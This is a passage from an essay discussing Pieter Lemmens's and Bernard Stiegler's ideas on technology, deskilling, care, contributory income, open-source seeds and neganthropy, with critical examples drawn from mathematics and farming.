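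He comes closest to the subject when he criticizes Kevin Kelly, the American writer who describes technology as a self-organizing force with wants of its own. Kelly thinks this force naturally creates order. Lemmens answers that technology can also destroy order, and that people can negotiate with it rather than merely serve its growth. The same answer would apply to anyone who welcomes superintelligence as the next stage of evolution, including Land.

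In the draft paper, Lemmens also doubts that technological progress will continue. He takes seriously the writers who expected dwindling oil to shrink industrial economies. Oil did not run out in the following decade, and computing grew enormously, so their forecast is a weak reason to dismiss superintelligence.

Stiegler made the stronger claim that calculation cannot produce the improbable. He thought machines that calculate from past data can only extend existing trends, whereas a bifurcation breaks with them. If he was right, even a superintelligence could not open a new future.

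Mathematics is a good test of this view, because people can check a proof whether a person or a machine found it. Suppose a program proved a theorem that experts had pursued for decades, using an approach none of them expected.

If "improbable" means something that experts had long failed to find and could not have predicted, such a proof would refute Stiegler's claim, and his argument gives no good reason to rule it out. He was too quick to infer what a machine can produce from how it works. A language model calculates probabilities, but a system can try many lines of argument and keep only those that pass a check. Evolution also works by variation and selection, without a mind, and Stiegler counted life as a source of negentropy.

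His defenders could say he meant a change in what people are trying to do. In this example, mathematicians would have chosen the theorem and settled what counted as a proof before the program ran, so it would have answered their question without giving them a new one.

This narrower claim could also turn out to be false. An AI system might introduce a concept that leads mathematicians to ask different questions, and that would count as a change of direction.

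Lemmens's worry about lost knowledge doesn't depend on the outcome, and it becomes more pressing as the machines improve. Mathematicians who can get a correct proof from a machine have less reason to spend years learning how to find one. But they might learn a great deal by studying the machine's proof, if universities and journals still reward them for taking the time.

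## The alternative: restoring knowledge and care through technology

Lemmens and Stiegler want technology that people learn from. They think this would require differently designed networks, an economy that rewards people for gaining knowledge, and institutions able to protect both. Lemmens calls this process deproletarianization, in which people would regain the knowledge they have lost by using the same machines that took it over.

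Stiegler calls the change of direction a bifurcation, which would begin the Neganthropocene, an age in which human technology counters entropy instead of adding to it. Lemmens and Hui report that he considered it an "improbable possibility" on which human survival depends. Mathematicians use the word bifurcation more exactly. Suppose a quantity *x* changes at the rate *rx* − *x*³. While *r* is negative, *x* always settles at zero. Once *r* is positive, the slightest disturbance sends *x* away from zero to one of two new resting points, √*r* or −√*r*. Anyone who can measure *r* can predict when this will happen. Stiegler names no such quantity for a society, so people can work toward his bifurcation but can't predict when it will happen.

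### What care means

In *Being and Time*, Heidegger used "care" for the way people live ahead of themselves, concerned with what they may become. Stiegler makes care a shared practice that depends on tools. Lemmens (2014), in *Bernard Stiegler on Agriculture as a Technical System*, uses farming as his example. A farmer who cares for a crop knows how to grow it and takes responsibility for how it turns out. Lemmens says that cultivation always does some violence to the natural world, so care in this sense isn't gentle. It also aims at more than staying alive. In his conference talk *Take Care*, Stiegler says that the farmer provides subsistence so that existence is not reduced to it.

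Lemmens writes that a technology acts as poison or medicine depending on whether it comes with a practice of care. This is close to circular. If "care" means whatever practice makes a technology beneficial, saying that a technology needs care gives no guidance until someone describes the practice.

### A web for interpretation

Today's Internet platforms mostly calculate what will keep a person watching. Stiegler wanted to rebuild them as a "hermeneutic web", named after hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, where people could interpret things together and see where they disagree. In *Social Autonomy and Heteronomy in the Age of ICT*, Lemmens lists features of digital networks that would help. People can reply and annotate, they do not have to follow the same broadcast at the same hour, and the networks can carry anything from a text to a genome sequence.

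Suppose a nursing school puts a recorded consultation online. An ordinary platform would count the views and suggest another video. On a hermeneutic web, students would mark the moments where they would have acted differently and explain why, and the software would put conflicting notes side by side. The software would still automate much of the work. Lemmens and Hui mention that Stiegler used Denis Diderot's idea of improvisation to argue that automation can be put to good use. A pianist who has practised scales until the fingers move automatically can attend to the music. Similarly, the software would sort the notes and leave the judgment to the students.

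Research on actual technologies, which Verbeek asked for in *The Struggle for Technology*, could show whether students would learn more this way. The same chatbot can explain a problem to a student or write her essay for her, so how a teacher sets the task may matter as much as the network's architecture.

Lemmens says in *Love and Realism* that a remedy "entails more than simply 'commonization'", because a network that belongs to everyone can still erode its users' abilities. He also doubts that companies will redesign their networks willingly. He and three co-authors had argued that industry has no incentive to democratize innovation beyond what markets or public institutions force on it. Building better networks would therefore also require an economy that gives someone a reason to do so.

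### Paying people to gain knowledge

Stiegler called this an economy of contribution, a term that Lemmens and Hui trace to the French economist Franck Cormerais. Its model is free software, which many of its users help to improve. In *Proletarianization, Deproletarianization, and the Rise of the Amateur*, Dillet (2017) writes that Stiegler thought demands for more purchasing power only tie people more closely to consumption, and that politicians on the left should call for more "purchasing knowledge" instead. His ideal is the amateur, in the old sense of someone who does a thing for love of it.

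The contributory income would pay for this. Stiegler modelled it on the French unemployment insurance for performers and stage technicians, who qualify by working 507 hours in a year. They can then draw benefits between engagements, which gives them time to rehearse and learn. He wanted everyone to receive an income while they developed their abilities, and to renew their right to it by using those abilities in projects of public value. A basic income like the one Srnicek and Williams propose has no such condition. Stiegler didn't oppose it, but he thought it insufficient because it leaves open what people will do with their time.

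Suppose software has taken over an accountant's work. On a basic income, she may or may not study how the program reaches its figures. A contributory income would give her a reason to, because she could renew that income by, for example, checking the books of local charities.

But someone has to decide what counts as a contribution. Performers' hours are easy to count because an employer has paid for them. The hours a man spends learning to look after his father are much harder to count, and an official who gets this wrong could leave him without an income. A basic income avoids that danger. Stiegler would probably let localities judge, but neighbours can be as narrow-minded as officials.

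Stiegler chose to test these ideas in Plaine Commune, a group of towns around Saint-Denis on the northern edge of Paris. The project had only just begun when Lemmens and Hui wrote about it, and Stiegler was promising a "truly smart city". One result was a "contributory clinic" in Saint-Denis, where parents, health workers and researchers studied together how screens affect small children. The clinic is a fair example of what he meant by care, since the parents investigated the problem instead of just receiving advice. It couldn't test his economic proposal, because the parents still had the same jobs and phones. Stiegler died in August 2020, before the contributory income had become a working scheme.

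### What open seeds can give back

Lemmens developed his own most detailed example in 2014, in an article on open-source biotechnology called "Re-taking Care" and in the shorter piece on Stiegler and agriculture. In his account, traditional farmers breed plants as well as grow them. Suppose a farmer saves wheat seed every year from the plants that did best in a dry summer. She gradually learns which ears to pick, how the variety grows in her heavier field, and which neighbour has seed worth swapping. Her choices change both the crop and her way of life.

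Now suppose she switches to a genetically engineered variety, and the company's contract forbids her to replant what she harvests. Her yields may go up, but whatever she notices in a dry summer no longer affects next year's seed, so she has less reason to look, and her children may never learn to. Scientists now select the seed. Lemmens adds that they increasingly work for large corporations, so they don't control the work either. He takes much of this from the sociologist Jack Kloppenburg, who argued that control over seed allows companies to turn farming into wage labour.

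American farmers had good reason to buy new seed every year long before genetic engineering. They took up hybrid maize from the 1930s, and its offspring don't reliably keep the qualities of the parent plants. Many gave up selecting seed because the hybrids yielded more. Lemmens's account of corporate control hardly allows for farmers who thought this exchange worthwhile.

He doesn't want them to refuse the technology. *Deproletarianizing Agriculture*, which shares most of its abstract with "Re-taking Care", calls the widespread rejection of it "a grave error" and puts its hope in open source. Stricter open-source software licences let anyone change a program, provided they release their version on the same terms. The Open Source Seed Initiative, which started in 2012, applies the idea to plants through a pledge, and a German group uses a licence contract. If a breeder gives a variety away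 without this condition, a company can breed from it and claim property rights in the result. Kloppenburg calls sharing under the condition a "protected commons".

With open-source seed, a farmer could again save, cross and exchange what she grows, and nobody could make her improvements proprietary. She would also have a reason to watch how her plants cope with a dry summer. Lemmens says that open source "may be the first vital step" towards farmers taking part in innovation again.

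Having a licence doesn't mean she knows how to select plants, though. If the neighbours who knew how have died, she will need trial plots and several seasons to learn. To alter a gene, she would also need a laboratory or scientists willing to work with her. *Open Genetic Code* similarly compares the kind of openness taking shape in synthetic biology, the design of new DNA sequences, to using a PC without knowing its operating system very well. Meanwhile, the restrictions on how farmers and breeders may use crops such as wheat stay in place.

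Lemmens also concedes that farmers who control their own innovation might turn away from ever more biotechnology, although he thinks that, from Stiegler's perspective, it is here to stay. This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusing biotechnology would be a grave error, because if the aim is to give farmers back the power to decide, nobody can say in advance that refusing would be a mistake.

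The example also bears on an objection, published in *Radical Philosophy* in 2021, that Stiegler puts proletarianization in the place of capitalism. Dillet confirms that Stiegler defines the proletarian by a loss of knowledge, whereas Marxists look at who owns the means of production. Knowledge and ownership don't always go together. A plant breeder at a chemical company may be highly skilled and still have no say in what she breeds. Farmers who own a seed cooperative may leave all the breeding to its laboratory and know no more than before. An analysis based only on lost knowledge will leave out the breeder's lack of power.

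Lemmens is less open to this objection than Stiegler. In *Love and Realism* he says that Stiegler fights only the proletarianizing tendencies of today's capitalism, while he opposes capitalism as such. He also wants to take the new farming technologies out of private hands, but he doesn't say who would then pay for the roughly ten years it takes to breed a new wheat variety.

Peter Sloterdijk offers a different test for good technology. He contrasts "allotechnology", which forces nature to work on principles foreign to it, with "homeotechnology", which cooperates with natural processes. Lemmens and Hui find this close to Stiegler's Neganthropocene, but they complain that Sloterdijk pays little attention to how technology affects people's minds. The seed example supports their complaint. Gene editing relies on repair mechanisms that cells already have, so edited wheat could well count as homeotechnology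 even if its owner forbade farmers to replant it.

### Who decides

As an institutional model, Stiegler revived the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's idea of an "internation". In 1920 Mauss argued that economically interdependent nations should also accept a moral interdependence and give up some sovereignty to make war less likely. Lemmens and Hui report that Stiegler wanted scholars to go first, by refusing to serve in the economic war between countries and signing a peace treaty backed by a new legislative body. In January 2020 a group he had brought together presented proposals in Geneva for linking local experiments like the one at Plaine Commune.

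Lemmens and Hui take the idea further, "most likely in deviation from Stiegler's own intentions". They ask whether the internation could lead to a global commons of knowledge, and eventually to a common authority that is neither private nor public in the usual sense. The first step would be to change how universities teach and fund research. They say that scholars already collaborate across borders, but that funders have steered this work towards commercial value.

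This would be hard. They themselves say the United Nations has no real executive power, and a league of scholars would have even less. Scholars can refuse to cooperate with a company, but the company can hire other people.

If an internation had real power, it would also matter in practice who defines a healthy society, a question Lemmens and Hui leave open. They note that Plato avoided the problem by leaving the definition to a philosopher-king. Stiegler's standard is whether people and groups keep developing, which he calls individuation. But a man who plays video games every evening may be content, and Stiegler would have to explain why he is ill. The clinic in Saint-Denis suggests part of an answer to who should decide, because it let parents do some of the diagnosing, although someone had already chosen screens as the thing to worry about.

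Lemmens and Hui also ask whether one theory of technology for all of humanity would help to make every culture the same. Hui's alternative is "cosmotechnics", the idea that each culture has used technical activity in its own way to join its picture of the universe to its moral order. Lemmens and Hui think neither Greek craft nor modern industry can serve as a model for the technical activity of people in China, India or the Amazon before industrial technology spread.

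Seeds illustrate this worry. A community that regards its maize as an ancestor might reject an open licence as firmly as a patent, because the licence would let any stranger breed from the plant. Stiegler could count this refusal as another way of adopting a technology with care. But then any decision the community made would be acceptable under his theory, which would no longer give a reason to prefer open seeds. Lemmens and Hui raise the question but don't try to settle it.

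### Entropy outside physics

Stiegler's standard for such decisions is neganthropy, the human production of negentropy, which he wanted to make the highest value of a new economy. Lemmens has mostly developed the part of this idea that concerns the mind. In *From Geocide to Geocare*, he objects that Earth System Science describes the technosphere in physical terms and leaves out thought and desire, without which nobody can explain how to make it less destructive. "Expanding the Noosphere and Re-elevating the Anthropos" (2024) returns to the subject. The noosphere is human thought considered as a layer of the planet. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, Stiegler concentrated on this layer and on the digital technology that now largely shapes it. The title suggests that Lemmens wants to enlarge the noosphere as well as repair it. Technophany lists the main title of his Stiegler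 memorial lecture that year as "Disillusioned Awakenings in Dark Times", so he presumably didn't think the turn had begun.

If entropy could be measured in a society as it can in a gas, people might use neganthropy to settle some of the disputes about health. A standard measure is the mathematician Claude Shannon's entropy of a set of shares, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which ecologists use to measure diversity. If a district grows four kinds of wheat in equal amounts, each share *p* is one quarter and *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one kind displaces the other three, *H* falls to zero. Monoculture therefore has the lowest possible entropy on this measure, whereas Stiegler would call the loss of diversity entropic.

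His defenders could answer that he was thinking of differences between places. If four villages each grow a different variety of wheat, *H* is zero in every village. If traders then mix the seed until all four grow the same blend, *H* rises to 1.39 in each village, but the villages have become alike, much as hot and cold water mix to become lukewarm. That resembles what Stiegler feared from global networks, but blending is a different process from one variety driving out all the others.

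Outside physics, Stiegler's entropy is a loose analogy. It can help people notice a likeness between worn-out soil and a deskilled profession, but it doesn't explain either. Contracts and hybrid seed explain why a farmer stopped selecting her wheat, and that explanation doesn't need the concept of entropy.

The analogy can also mislead, because regaining knowledge and helping the planet recover can conflict. Lemmens and Hui seem to treat them as one process when they write that the Neganthropocene would turn the biosphere into "an engine of negentropy again". But a hermeneutic web might teach millions of people and still use more electricity than the platforms it replaced.
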